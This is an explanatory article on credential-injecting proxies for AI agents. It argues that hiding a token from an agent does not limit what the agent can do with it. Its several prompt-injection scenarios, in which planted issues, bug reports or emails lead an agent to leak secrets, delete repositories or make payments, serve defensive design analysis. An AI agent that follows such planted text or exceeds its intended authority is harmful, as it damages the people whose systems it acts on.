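# Hiding a credential from an AI agent and limiting what the agent can do with it

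## Agents, credentials and the proxies that hold them

A credential-injecting proxy is a program that holds a secret, such as an API key, and adds it to the requests an AI agent sends to other services. The agent can then use the secret without seeing it. Several companies now build such proxies, mostly to stop attackers from tricking an agent into giving its secrets away. But a proxy that hides a secret well may hardly limit what the agent can do with it.

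### Why agents hold credentials

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. A tool can be a command line, a browser, or a function that sends a request to another company's service. By contrast, a model without tools suggests a list of steps, and the user has to open the calendar, create the ticket and run the pipeline (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*).

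Most services do such things only for a caller that presents a credential, a secret the service accepts as proof that the caller may make the request. Infisical's *Credential Brokering for AI Agents, Explained* gives the example of an agent that writes software. It might need an API key for the company that runs the language model and an access token for GitHub, the site that stores the code. An API is the set of requests a service accepts from other programs. Agents used for a wider range of tasks may also need database passwords or the keys that let a user log in to a remote machine. Infisical sells software that stores secrets and delivers them to the programs that need them.

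Many of these credentials are bearer tokens. *RFC 6750* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the internet specification for sending such tokens over the web, defines a bearer token as one that anyone who possesses it can use in any way that any other possessor can. The sender does not have to prove anything further, for instance by signing the request with a private key. The sender usually puts the token in the Authorization header, a line at the top of the request, and the server serves the request if the token is valid. A token can carry limits, such as an expiry time or a scope (which resources and operations it covers), and the server refuses requests that go beyond them. Within those limits, the server does not check who sent the request or why.

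### How a secret leaks

The easiest way to let an agent use a credential is to give it the token itself. Many agent frameworks guide developers to keep API keys as unencrypted environment variables, according to the survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026). An environment variable is a named value that a program receives when it starts and can read at any time. A token stored this way can easily end up in the model's context, which is the text the model can read when it decides what to do next. The context includes the model's instructions, the conversation so far, the files and web pages it has opened, and the output of every command it has run. A token enters the context when the agent prints its environment variables while looking for a configuration error, or when a user pastes the token into the chat.

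Agent software then copies the token to other places. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) lists conversation histories, execution logs, memory stores, generated code and error reports. Engineers built these systems to keep text and make it easy to find, so they are bad places for a secret. The company that runs the model may log the context too, as Infisical's *Agent Proxy* warns. All of this copying can happen without an attacker. Programmers were leaving secrets in code well before agents wrote much of it. The security company GitGuardian counted 23.8 million secrets in public GitHub commits from 2024 alone, though Kenney and colleagues, who cite the figure, caution that a detected secret may not have been live.

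When a stray copy of a credential is stolen, the cause is usually prompt injection, in which the model follows text planted in material it reads as if it were an instruction. This works because the model receives the user's request and a stranger's web page as one stretch of text. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026), a workshop paper on detecting stolen credentials, describes how the context window may hold API keys and passwords alongside web pages, emails and tool output, and how a planted payload can redirect the agent toward revealing the credentials it needs for its work.

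Infisical describes a plausible way for an agent to leak a credential. An attacker files an issue (a bug report) containing instructions against a software project. An agent assigned to resolve issues reads it and, if the model follows the instructions, sends its environment variables to the attacker. Because the GitHub token among them is a bearer token, the attacker can use it from any computer until it expires or someone revokes it.

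Filtering an agent's output is a weak way to stop it from leaking a credential. Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) point out in *CapSeal* that a model can transform or paraphrase a credential before it leaves through a tool's parameters or a log, so a filter that searches for the exact string will miss an encoded copy. According to Kenney and colleagues, no published defence fully prevents prompt injection, so developers can't rely on the model to ignore planted text either. Jin and colleagues attribute the problem to the agent's ability to both use and reveal a bearer credential that it holds. A proxy keeps the credential away from the agent but still lets the agent use it.

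### One request through the proxy

Infisical (2026) released a product of this kind, Agent Proxy, on 30 July 2026. Its launch statement describes the mechanism in terms of two settings. The host pattern identifies the service by its server name, such as api.github.com, and the injection point specifies where in the request the proxy should put the credential.

An administrator first stores the real token in Infisical's secrets manager and starts the proxy, preferably on a separate machine. A wrapper command then launches the agent with settings listed in Infisical's *Standalone Agent Proxy*. These settings send the agent's web requests to the proxy and put a placeholder, useless to a thief, in the environment variable that would have held the token. The wrapper also makes the agent's software accept encryption certificates that the proxy issues. Otherwise, the proxy could not read the encrypted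 traffic between the agent and GitHub or insert anything into it.

A call to GitHub then runs as follows.

1. The agent writes a request to api.github.com and puts the placeholder, for example `__github_token__`, where the token would go.
2. The agent's software sends the request to the proxy instead of to GitHub. Along with it goes a short-lived token that identifies the agent to the proxy and that GitHub never needs.
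3. The proxy checks the agent's identity and compares the destination with the host patterns of the services this agent may use.
4. On a match, the proxy swaps the placeholder for the real token.
5. The proxy forwards the request over an ordinary encrypted connection. GitHub receives a valid token and serves the request.
6. GitHub's response travels back through the proxy to the agent, which now has the data and still has no token.

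The injection point matters because services differ in where they expect a credential. Most take it in a header, but the messaging service Telegram takes it in the web address, as Infisical's *Proxied services* notes. For services that use a header, the placeholder is optional because the proxy can write the header itself, replacing anything the agent sent there. Infisical recommends a placeholder partly because agents often refuse to attempt a call unless they have something that looks like a key.

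Kenney and colleagues ran a small test of a similar product made by their employer, Corvic AI. Code in a sandbox (a closed-off environment for running programs) called GitHub without setting an Authorization header, and GitHub responded as it would to a logged-in user. But a call to an economic data service at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis failed, because the product put the key in a header and the service reads it from the query, the part of a web address after the question mark.

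Other implementations follow much the same principle but place the proxy differently. In Docker's *Manage credentials*, the proxy runs on the user's computer and overwrites the header of requests that leave a sandbox, while the sandbox holds only a dummy value. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which reports on agents in healthcare, describes a small companion program that runs next to each agent. The agent sends its requests to that program at a local address, and the program adds the key and passes them on. Infisical also names Anthropic, Vercel, Cloudflare and LangChain as companies that have arrived at the same pattern. Infisical has an interest in saying so, but the Docker and healthcare cases suggest that the idea has spread.

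### What the proxy checks

In addition to the host pattern and injection point, Infisical's documentation describes a permission called "Proxy", which an administrator must grant to each agent's own identity for each service. The permission lets the agent have a secret applied to its traffic but does not let it read the secret. The proxy rechecks the permission every 60 seconds by default, so an agent soon loses the use of the credential after an administrator withdraws the permission. By default, the proxy forwards requests to destinations that match no service untouched and without any credential, because agents spend much of their time reading documentation and downloading packages. An administrator can choose to block these requests instead. The proxy governs only the traffic that reaches it. A tool that ignores the proxy settings connects directly to the internet, though without the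 real token.

These rules determine who is calling, which service the call is for, and where the credential goes, but they do little to limit what the request does. The closest they come is allowing a host pattern to include the beginning of a path, the part of a web address that follows the server's name. However, the documentation on proxied services states that "Host patterns are for routing only." A path also can't always distinguish one operation from another. On GitHub, a request to read a repository's details and a request to delete the repository go to the same address. They differ only in the HTTP method, the word at the start of a request that tells the server which kind of operation to perform, and Agent Proxy's patterns cannot specify a method.

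Infisical has since deprecated Agent Proxy. Existing set-ups keep working, but new ones must use its replacement, Agent Vault, which shares its name with an open-source forerunner from April 2026. Agent Vault works in the same way but also lets an administrator restrict any service to certain HTTP methods and path prefixes. This restriction is optional, so two companies running the same product can hide the token equally well but give their agents very different amounts of power.

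### MCP servers with credentials of their own

Like a proxy, a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server can stand between an agent and a token. Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024 as a common way to connect AI applications with external systems. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent through this protocol, often using a credential of its own. Suppose an administrator puts a GitHub token in the server's configuration. The agent calls a tool named, for example, "create pull request" and supplies a repository and a title. The server builds a request containing the token, sends it to GitHub and returns the result. This involves no placeholder, but the agent can still use the token without seeing it.

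An agent behind a general proxy can compose any web request, whereas an agent using an MCP server can only call the tools the server offers. How much protection that gives depends on the tools. A server with a single tool that accepts any GitHub address and any method is as open as a proxy, while a server whose only tool opens pull requests in one repository is much more restrictive. Servers can also label a tool as read-only or destructive. These labels, which the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol call hints, describe what a tool does but don't by themselves prevent the agent from calling it.

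### A coding agent and a broad token

An invented example illustrates the difference between hiding a token and limiting its use. A company keeps its software in repositories, each of which holds the code and history of one project, and asks a coding agent to fix a bug in one of them. The agent has to read the code, push (upload) its correction to one branch, and open one pull request. A branch is a separate line of changes that leaves the main version alone, and a pull request is a proposal that colleagues review before anyone merges the correction into the main version.

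The agent works behind a credential-injecting proxy. The proxy holds a token valid for 40 repositories and five kinds of operation: read, push, open a pull request, change settings, and delete. It adds this token to any request the agent sends to the code-hosting service, and its only rules are a host pattern and an injection point. These numbers are made up, and a real token could allow more or less.

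A token that allows five operations on each of forty repositories permits 200 combinations of operation and repository. The task needs three of them: reading, pushing and opening a pull request, all in the same repository. The agent has to push to only one branch there, but the token lets it push to all of them.

Suppose the proxy works perfectly, so the token never appears in the agent's context, environment or logs, and planted text cannot extract it. The agent must still read the bug report, which may contain text from anyone, and it can still send requests to the proxy. Hiding the token therefore doesn't settle what authority the agent has, meaning every effect it can bring about, directly or by getting another program to act.

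## Knowing a secret, being able to use it, and the authority it confers

A party knows a credential's value if it can write down the characters. It can have the credential used if it can get requests sent with the credential attached, and it can pass the credential on if it can let someone else use it too. Its authority is what it can bring about as a result. Whoever holds a bearer token usually has all of these at once, but a party can have some without the others. For example, an agent behind a credential-injecting proxy can do a great deal with a token whose value it doesn't know. Someone who has memorised a revoked token can do nothing with it.

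### Permission and authority

This section's distinction between permission and authority comes from research on object capabilities, an approach to access control in which a program can affect only the things it holds a reference to. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro (2003) define permission as what a program may do to an object it can access directly. Authority also includes the effects it can cause indirectly, through permitted interactions with other programs.

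Miller and Shapiro's example has two programs, Alice and Bob, and a file that lists a computer's user accounts. Alice has permission to read the file and to talk to Bob, who doesn't have permission to read it. If she sends him copies of the text, Bob has authority to read the file, with Alice "acting as his proxy". Miller's thesis, *Robust Composition* (2006), has a similar example for writing. Bob has permission to talk to Alice, and he can change the file as long as she writes whatever he asks her to.

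The coding agent corresponds to Bob, the credential-injecting proxy to Alice, and the code-hosting service to the file. An auditor who asked which programs hold a token for the service would find the proxy but miss the agent, even though the agent can delete a repository if the proxy forwards its request.

For this reason Miller calls an analysis based only on permissions unsafe. Calculating a program's exact eventual authority isn't feasible, because it depends on how every program along the way will behave, so he uses upper bounds. For a crude bound, the analyst assumes that the programs in between will do anything they can. For a tighter one, the analyst takes into account the known behaviour of those programs that he or she is prepared to rely on. For the coding agent, the crude bound is everything the proxy's token allows, and the tighter bound excludes whatever the proxy reliably refuses.

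### Strings and handles

A capability is a reference that both identifies an object and gives permission to use it. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, note that computer systems have represented capabilities in very different ways. In a "password capability" system such as Amoeba, a capability is a string of bits, and anyone who learns the string has the capability. In KeyKOS and EROS, the operating system keeps capabilities apart from ordinary data. A program never sees the bits and instead holds a handle, such as a position in a list that the operating system maintains for it.

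Miller compares this position to a Unix file descriptor. When a program opens a file, Unix returns a small number, say 3, which the program then uses to read or write. Another program that learns the number gains nothing, because Unix will look up 3 in that program's own list. A secret string, such as a bearer token, offers no such protection because it is data. Miller and Shapiro describe access to data as "knowledge limited rather than permission limited", because a program that can work out a number has that number, whether it is 3 or somebody's private key.

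Miller and colleagues use a 1984 argument by W. E. Boebert to show why it matters how a system represents capabilities. Suppose a system has two clearance levels. Bob, at the upper level, may read from both levels but write only to the upper one, so that he can't leak secrets to the lower level. Alice, at the lower level, has a capability to write to the lower memory. She stores that capability there as if it were ordinary text, and Bob reads it and can then use it to copy secrets down. Boebert concluded that capabilities alone could not enforce the rule. Miller and colleagues answer that the attack works only if capabilities can be copied wherever data can. If the system separates capabilities from data and lets only data cross between the levels, Bob never receives Alice's capability.

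A placeholder resembles a handle, such as a file descriptor. If the agent prints it, logs it or emails it to an attacker, the recipient still doesn't have the token, because only the proxy can connect the placeholder to the real value. This limits copying of the token but not the agent's use of it, just as a program can overwrite a file it has open without seeing the file descriptor's internals.

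The resemblance is also incomplete because a file descriptor identifies one file, whereas the placeholder in the coding example stands for a token that covers 40 repositories. The agent names the repository separately, in the web address. Miller and Shapiro illustrate the problem with such naming using two Unix commands that copy a file. The command `cp foo.txt bar.txt` gives the program two names, so the program has to run with access to all of the user's files to be able to open whichever ones the user names. With `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the user's command shell opens the two files first and gives the program two descriptors, which are all it needs. An agent behind a broad proxy is like `cp` because it sends a name, and the token behind the proxy has to cover whatever the agent might name.

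When a proxy adds the token without needing a placeholder, the agent uses the token's authority without selecting it. Miller and colleagues call this ambient authority and compare it to a world of doors without keys, where each door opens by itself for anyone allowed through. A placeholder makes the agent indicate which credential it means to use, but this helps little if the agent has been persuaded to use it.

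Hiding the token also doesn't stop the agent from letting others use it, since the agent can send a request on a stranger's behalf and return the answer. The proxy does provide a way to end this access. Miller and colleagues describe an old method for granting access that can later be withdrawn, which they trace to a 1974 thesis by D. D. Redell. One program, Alice, gives another, Bob, a forwarder that relays Bob's messages to a third, Carol. Alice can turn the forwarder off, and then Bob's reference to it stops working, as does every copy Bob has handed out. A credential-injecting proxy can work in the same way. Once an administrator tells it to stop serving an agent, the agent and everyone it was relaying for lose the use of the token, and nobody has to replace the token.

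### Counting what the agent can do

Let t be a credential and R(t) the set of requests the service accepts when t is attached. Let P be the set of requests the proxy permits this caller to make with t. A request takes effect only if the proxy forwards it and the service accepts it, so it has to belong to both sets. The agent's direct authority through the proxy is therefore their intersection:

R(t) ∩ P

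If P contains every request, the intersection equals R(t). The expression does not depend on whether the agent knows t. The word "direct" matters because an accepted request can start other programs. For example, a push might start an automated build that has its own credentials, and the formula does not cover what the build does.

*Proof-of-Continuity* (Gallo, 2026), a preprint on how authority passes through chains of programs, represents a token in nearly the same way, as a set of pairs, each joining an operation to a resource. In those terms, the coding agent's token contains 200 pairs, and fixing the bug requires three.

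The proxy's only rule about where requests may carry the token is a host pattern. All 200 pairs involve requests to a matching host, so P excludes none of them, and the agent can still reach every pair it could reach when it held the token. Only three of the pairs serve a purpose in this task, and 40 of the other 197 delete a repository.

Pairs are a coarse unit because the push pair covers every branch, so even an agent limited to the three pairs could do more than its task requires. The count also doesn't measure danger, since reading 39 unrelated repositories may do less harm than deleting one important repository. It only shows how much access the company has left open. The company can reduce this by issuing a token with a smaller R(t) or by giving the proxy a smaller P.

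The table sets out who can do what with the example's token. Its third row imagines a proxy that permits only the three pairs.

| Party | Knows the token | Can have it used | Can pass on its value | Pairs within reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent given the token itself | Yes | Yes | Yes | 200 |
| Agent behind the example's proxy | No | Yes | No | 200 |
| Agent behind a proxy limited to the task | No | Yes | No | 3 |
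| Thief with a copy of the token | Yes | Yes | Yes | 200 |
| Thief with a copy of the placeholder | No | No | No | 0 |
| Stranger whose planted text the agent behind the example's proxy follows | No | Through the agent | No | Up to 200 |

Kenney and colleagues reached a similar judgment about their employer's proxy. They scored threats by multiplying likelihood by impact, each rated from 1 to 5. Hiding the credential cut the score for an agent finding a secret in its environment from 20 to 4, but the score for a connection with more privileges than it needs fell only from 20 to 15. These scores are the researchers' ratings, not measurements. They attribute the smaller drop to the fact that hiding a token does not narrow what the service will accept from it.

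### Hardy's compiler

The stranger in the table's last row gets a program to use authority the stranger lacks. Security researchers call a program misled in this way a confused deputy. The name comes from *The Confused Deputy* (1988), in which Hardy tells what he calls a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Users could run it and name a file to receive optional debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features people used and wrote them to (SYSX)STAT, a file in the same directory. To allow this, engineers gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in SYSX.

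The company's billing records, (SYSX)BILL, were also in SYSX. A user learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the place to put the debugging output. When the compiler tried to open the file for writing, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had its license, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy rejects each of the obvious repairs. The compiler can't refuse file names in other directories, because users have good reasons to send output there. It can't refuse everything in SYSX either, since some users may have legitimate access to files there, and the name SYSX didn't exist when programmers wrote the output code. A rule against (SYSX)BILL alone would leave the other sensitive files exposed. The output code was correct when it was written and became wrong only when somebody gave the compiler the license.

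He attributes the problem to the compiler running with authority from two sources. Its license let it write statistics, and the user's authority let it write the user's output, but it had no way to tell the operating system which it meant to use. Tymshare added a system call that let a program "switch hats". The compiler could now ask to open (SYSX)BILL on the user's authority alone, and the request would properly fail. But some applications soon needed more than two hats, and the system had other kinds of authority besides access to files.

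Hardy prefers to solve the problem with capabilities. The compiler holds one capability for the statistics file and receives another from the user for the output file. Because each capability both identifies a file and authorizes writing to it, the user can't name the billing file without already having access to it.

### The misled agent

In the coding example, the agent is the more obvious deputy. The company gives it authority over the repositories, and a stranger uses a bug report to tell it to delete one. Gallo's formal definition of a confused deputy has four conditions: the user lacks a privilege, the deputy has it, the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy exercises the privilege as a consequence. If a bug report counts as a request, all four hold here.

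Hiding the token doesn't affect any of them. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), an analysis of security gaps in multi-agent systems, lists the confused deputy and token theft as separate threats. In a theft, the attacker takes a credential and uses it elsewhere. With a confused deputy, "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended."

Hardy's remedy doesn't work well for a language model. Miller, Yee and Shapiro argue that a deputy has to keep each authority associated with its purpose. Ordinary code can do this with separate variables, but a model has to infer each tool's purpose from its context, where an attacker can write. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls a model an "inherently confusable deputy". David C argues that developers can fix a classical confused deputy but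 can only reduce the risk from a model, because a model doesn't enforce any boundary between data and instructions. Capabilities may not fully protect conventional programs either. *Object-Capability as a Means of Permission and Authority in Software Systems* (2019) cites a proof by Rajani, Garg and Rezk that capabilities cannot prevent all attacks.

David C also passes on a simple rule from a discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The rule would stop the deletion, since a stranger can't delete the company's repository. But it would also stop the repair, because an agent that fixes bugs has to read what strangers write about them, and a stranger can't push to the repository.

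*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) uses "confused deputy" more narrowly, for cases where a logged-in user gets an agent to access something the user isn't allowed to. Its example is an employee who asks for everyone's salary from an agent that can read the personnel database. By its definitions, the planted bug report would be indirect prompt injection, because the instruction comes from an unauthenticated source and the action doesn't serve the task. If the agent deleted the repository through its own bad judgment, with no attacker involved, that would be capability misuse. The causes differ, but in all three cases the agent uses authority it has, so hiding the token doesn't prevent the action.

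### The proxy that serves it

It is less clear that the proxy is a confused deputy, but there is a case for calling it one. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) argues that the software carrying out an untrusted model's tool calls becomes a confused deputy if it checks only that a tool exists and that the values supplied have the right form. A proxy that checks only the host seems to make the same mistake, because it uses its authority to carry out a request shaped by an attacker.

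But the agent was meant to have access. An administrator configured the proxy to attach this token to any request the agent sends to the code-hosting service, which includes deletion requests. The case therefore doesn't meet Gallo's first condition, that the caller lacks the privilege. *Capability Myths Demolished* defines a deputy as a program that manages authorities coming from multiple sources, and a proxy with one token and one agent has no second source to confuse with the first. The proxy is working as configured, so the fault lies in the configuration.

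Until someone writes a rule against deletion into the proxy, "overprivileged" describes the coding example better than "confused", even if the administrator only meant the agent to fix bugs. The distinction affects the repair. A confused proxy lacks information about whose authority each request should draw on. The proxy in the coding example already has that information, so the repair is to give it a smaller grant.

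### A proxy with several credentials

Hardy's diagnosis fits much better once a proxy holds credentials for more than one purpose. In *Caging the Agents*, the proxy is a companion program that holds keys for the Anthropic API, GitHub, the project-tracking service Linear and Google's cloud. An attacker who takes over the agent can use the proxy but doesn't get the raw keys. The proxy limits the number, size and destination of the agent's requests, but a single small request to an approved host can still delete something.

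Pooling credentials can also give an agent more authority than the company intended. Suppose the company has a second agent, which writes documentation. The company intends it to use a token that can only read the 40 repositories, so it allows 40 pairs. The same proxy also holds a release program's token, which allows all 200 pairs. If the proxy chooses a token by host alone, it may attach the release token to the documentation agent's requests. If it tries each token until one works, it will attach the release token whenever the agent requests something the read-only token doesn't allow. Either way, the documentation agent can reach all 200 pairs, although no administrator would have put the release token in its environment.

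All of Gallo's conditions hold here, with the documentation agent as the user and the proxy as the deputy. Miller and colleagues warn against trying every available credential, as the proxy does. Gallo calls the result authority mixing, and shows that it remains possible wherever a program may use any credential it holds without regard to the request that caused the action. Binding a token cryptographically to its rightful holder doesn't help, since the proxy is the rightful holder of both tokens. *Beyond Proof of Possession* (2026), which builds on Gallo's model, describes the failure as a divergence between authority and causality: the program uses a privilege it holds but that the triggering request didn't carry.

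The solution is to let each request use only its caller's authority. A proxy can do this with a separate grant for each agent and each credential, as Infisical's product does. When a request passes through several programs, *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes limiting it to actions that every participant in the chain is allowed to take. Gallo's model similarly requires that no step have more authority than the one before it. The model assumes that programs can prove which request caused which step, and leaves the method of proof to other work.

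Either rule would return the documentation agent to its 40 pairs, but neither would help the coding agent unless somebody also decided what its task requires. If the company starts the chain with all 200 pairs, a deletion prompted by a stranger's bug report stays within the limit at every step. The same deletion fails if the company starts with only the three pairs for the task.

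## When a proxy acts as an oracle

Cryptographers call a component an oracle if it answers queries using a secret that the party asking never sees. For example, an attacker with access to a decryption oracle can get messages decrypted without knowing the key. A credential-injecting proxy is an oracle in this sense, because an agent can use it to get requests authenticated without knowing the credential.

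### A signing oracle

In a digital signature scheme, the owner signs messages with a private key, and anyone can check the signatures with the matching public key. Take a toy version in which the private key is 7 and the public key is the pair 33 and 3. To sign the message 2, the owner raises 2 to the 7th power, which gives 128, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33, which is 29. To check the signature, anyone can raise 29 to the 3rd power, divide by 33, and see that the remainder is 2 again. (With numbers this small, anyone could also work out the 7. Real keys have hundreds of digits.)

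A signing oracle is a machine that holds the private key, 7 in this example, and signs any message it receives. An attacker who sends it the message 2 gets back 29, a valid signature, without learning the key.

The standard definition of a secure signature scheme assumes that the attacker has a signing oracle, which signs any message the attacker submits. The scheme counts as secure if the attacker still has almost no chance of producing a valid signature on a message it never submitted. This is a sensible test of whether signatures give away the key, but it ignores the harm an attacker can do with signatures from the oracle. If the attacker submits an order to pay it $10,000, the bank will accept the signed order even though the scheme is secure.

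In 2012, attackers used the signing system at the software company Adobe as an oracle. Adobe signs its programs so that computers can recognise them as genuine. Adobe (2012) announced that two malicious utilities, one of which extracts scrambled passwords from Windows, carried valid Adobe signatures dated 25 and 26 July. Adobe kept its private keys in hardware security modules, devices built to use keys without releasing them. A spokesperson said that the key had not left its module, according to SecurityWeek's *Adobe Revoking Code Signing Certificate Used To Sign Malware*. The attackers had broken into a build server, a machine that turns source code into finished programs. The server could only send requests to the signing system, but this was enough to get the utilities signed. Adobe believed that the attackers requested the signatures "via the standard protocol used for valid Adobe software",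 according to The Next Web's *Adobe finds a code-signing server has been hacked* (2012).

Adobe still had to respond much as if someone had stolen the key. It revoked the certificate for all code signed after 10 July and issued newly signed updates for the affected products. Its interim signing service also had people verify offline that each file was Adobe software. This check controlled what the key would sign, which the hardware module's control over copying did not do.

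### What the proxy answers

For a proxy, the query is a request and the hidden input is the credential. The answer is the service's response, together with any change the request makes. A signing oracle with private key k returns Sign(k, m) for a message m. A proxy with token t turns a request q into

(response, new state) = Service(t, q, old state)

where "state" means the data the service holds. For a deletion, the response may be an empty acknowledgement, and all the harm is in the new state.

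The attacker can keep a signature and show it to anyone later, which is why Adobe had to revoke its certificate. But a proxy's response normally contains nothing that would authenticate another request, so the attacker can't use the token again once an administrator cuts off the agent's access. The attacker still keeps any data already copied, and the company can't restore a deleted repository unless it has a backup.

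An oracle may also refuse some queries. The coding agent's proxy withholds the token only from requests to other hosts, so it answers queries about all 40 repositories.

### Why hiding the credential doesn't confine the agent

The argument has three premises.

1. The service accepts or refuses a request according to the credential presented, whoever composed the request.
2. The proxy presents the credential with any request the agent sends to that service.
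3. The agent may send requests that its owner did not intend, because it follows planted text or makes a mistake.

Requests the owner did not intend can therefore succeed even if the agent never sees the credential. This also requires the credential to cover some of those requests, as the broad token in the coding example does.

Hiding the token is no reply to this argument, but each premise has exceptions.

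### Services that check more than the credential

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) illustrates the first premise with an example in which a user asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox. One message contains planted text asking for a payment. The agent passes the job to a finance agent but omits the restriction that the task was read-only. A payment tool then receives a valid credential and makes the payment. The service at the end of this chain can verify the caller, but it cannot detect that a sentence in an email caused the request.

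Some services do check more than a token. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, describes one method in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*. The client, the program that calls the service, has a private key and sends a newly signed proof with each request. The service accepts the token only with a proof from the right key. The IETF notes that a stolen token is useless on its own if the client's software doesn't let anyone extract the key.

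The proof shows only that the sender can use the key. The specification says that an attacker who gets code running inside a browser application can use the signing key too, and that there is "most likely no feasible defense" except to keep such code out. A misled AI agent creates the same problem. Its request comes from the expected program with a valid proof, whether the agent or the proxy does the signing. Checking the caller's network address doesn't reveal that the agent was misled either, because the request comes from the proxy's usual address.

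Other checks concern the operation itself. A code-hosting service can refuse direct changes to a protected branch, or require a second person's approval before anyone merges code into it. In Help Net Security's interview *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, recommends enforcing branch protection in the version control system so that it holds even if an agent gets around its own rules. If the service requires something that neither the agent nor the proxy can supply, such as a colleague's approval, the first premise is false for that operation. It remains true where the service requires only the credential, as it does for all 200 pairs in the coding example.

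### Proxies that filter

The second premise describes a proxy that adds the credential without looking at what the request does. *Credential proxy*, a tutorial from the machine-learning software company ZenML, uses a proxy like this. The agent runs commands in one container (an isolated environment for a program), and the proxy runs in another. The agent has to look up a fact in a mock wiki that accepts only requests with a valid token, which the proxy adds.

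If an attacker plants an instruction in a wiki page telling the agent to send them the wiki token, the attempt fails because the agent's container doesn't have the token. But if the wiki also allowed deletions and the planted instruction were to delete something, the proxy would add the token to that request as well.

ZenML says that any call to an allowed host gets the token, "whatever the path or method", so the pattern stops theft of the token but doesn't by itself authorize particular operations. The agent's container holds a separate token for access to the proxy. An agent under an attacker's influence could read that token and call the proxy directly, but it still wouldn't obtain the wiki token. For real use, ZenML recommends restricting the proxy to certain hosts, paths and methods, or giving each agent its own rules.

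Thakker calls a proxy that attaches credentials to any request "a confused deputy waiting for instructions". He uses the term more loosely than Hardy did, but his practical point doesn't depend on the label. He says that a proxy concentrates an agent's authority without removing any of it, and so needs a separate identity for each agent, the minimum necessary privileges, and a list of permitted destinations. "Concentrates" fits best when one proxy holds many credentials, since with a single token the agent's authority stays the same.

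A proxy can do more than the one in ZenML's demonstration does, because every request passes through it. In *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)*, a draft submitted to the IETF, Hartman (2026) lists the ability to inspect, log and filter each request and response as a strength of what he calls a proxy gateway. The second premise therefore depends on how the proxy is configured, and a company can make it false by writing rules. However, Hartman notes that the proxy then "must understand the request/response format of every target API it mediates". The server's name is enough to decide where to put a token, but telling a harmless request from a harmful one depends on how each service formats its requests.

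Even when the proxy enforces rules, a misled agent can still misuse whatever they permit. If the company blocks deletions but allows pushes to every repository, the agent can still push to the wrong one.

### Models that refuse

A model may recognise planted text and ignore it, as developers train models to do. If a model always did so, the third premise would be false for attacks. But Kenney and colleagues cite a 2024 benchmark of ten defences against prompt injection in which none proved robust. The benchmark is weak evidence of how often current models fail, but even rare failures matter when a proxy acts as an oracle.

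Suppose, for illustration, that planted text gets past a model once in a thousand attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of a thousand succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker can study what failed and try something different. A low failure rate makes each attempt less likely to work, but it doesn't make any request impossible, and one request may be enough to delete a repository.

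Thakker similarly advises security teams to assume when testing that "an injection will eventually work" and then measure how far the hijacked agent gets, which controls hold, and how long it takes anyone to notice.

Refusing planted instructions also doesn't prevent an agent's own mistakes. If the coding agent confuses two repositories with similar names, there may be no suspicious text for it to notice. In the most expensive agent incident Thakker had seen that year, agents on one engineer's account spent roughly $500,000 on cloud infrastructure in about 36 hours. He doesn't explain the cause, but he contrasts the incident with an attack, in which he would expect the agent to stay quiet.

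### Forwarding ssh-agent

Programmers had to deal with this kind of oracle long before AI agents. SSH is the usual way to log in to a remote computer and run commands on it. A user can log in by signing data specific to the connection with a private key, and the server checks the signature against the user's public key. Many people use a program called ssh-agent, which holds their private keys in memory and signs data for other programs, so they don't have to type a passphrase for every login.

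OpenSSH, the most widely used version of SSH, also lets a user forward access to ssh-agent. Someone who logs in from a laptop to one server can then log in from that server to a second, using the key on the laptop. *SSH agent restriction* (2022), by the OpenSSH developer Damien Miller, explains that forwarding lets remote hosts use private keys without exposing the keys themselves. Requests from a remote host used to look the same to ssh-agent as requests from the laptop.

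If an attacker controls the remote host, the attack works as follows.

1. The user logs in to host A, which the attacker controls, and forwards access to ssh-agent.
2. The attacker's program on A opens a connection to host B, where the user also has an account.
3. To log in, the program needs a signature over data specific to this connection. It sends the data back to ssh-agent on the laptop.
4. The program ssh-agent signs the data with the user's key and returns the signature.
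5. The attacker's program passes the signature to B, which logs it in as the user.

The key never leaves the laptop, but the attacker has what Damien Miller calls "full use of the keys held in the agent". Each premise of the argument about proxies has a counterpart here: B checks only the signature, ssh-agent signs what it receives, and someone other than the user chooses the request.

Users could already get some protection by making a key expire after a set time or having ssh-agent ask for confirmation before each signature. But few people used these options, and the confirmation window couldn't show which host the login was for. An attacker who knew when the user was about to log in could send a request at the same moment and hope the user would approve it.

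It is safer to avoid forwarding altogether. In a comment on Edge (2022), *Restricting SSH agent keys*, Damien Miller advises using the ProxyJump option wherever possible. With ProxyJump, the laptop itself logs in to B, and host A only passes along encrypted traffic, so A never gets to request a signature.

### Destination constraints

For cases where people still need forwarding, OpenSSH 8.9 introduced destination constraints in 2022. A user adding a key to ssh-agent can list the hosts and accounts the key may log in to, and the route each login may take. For example, the key might be allowed to log in to host A under any username, to host B only as "perseus", and to host C only as "medea" and only through A. ssh-agent then refuses a request to log in to B through A, even though both hosts are on the list. This would stop the attack above.

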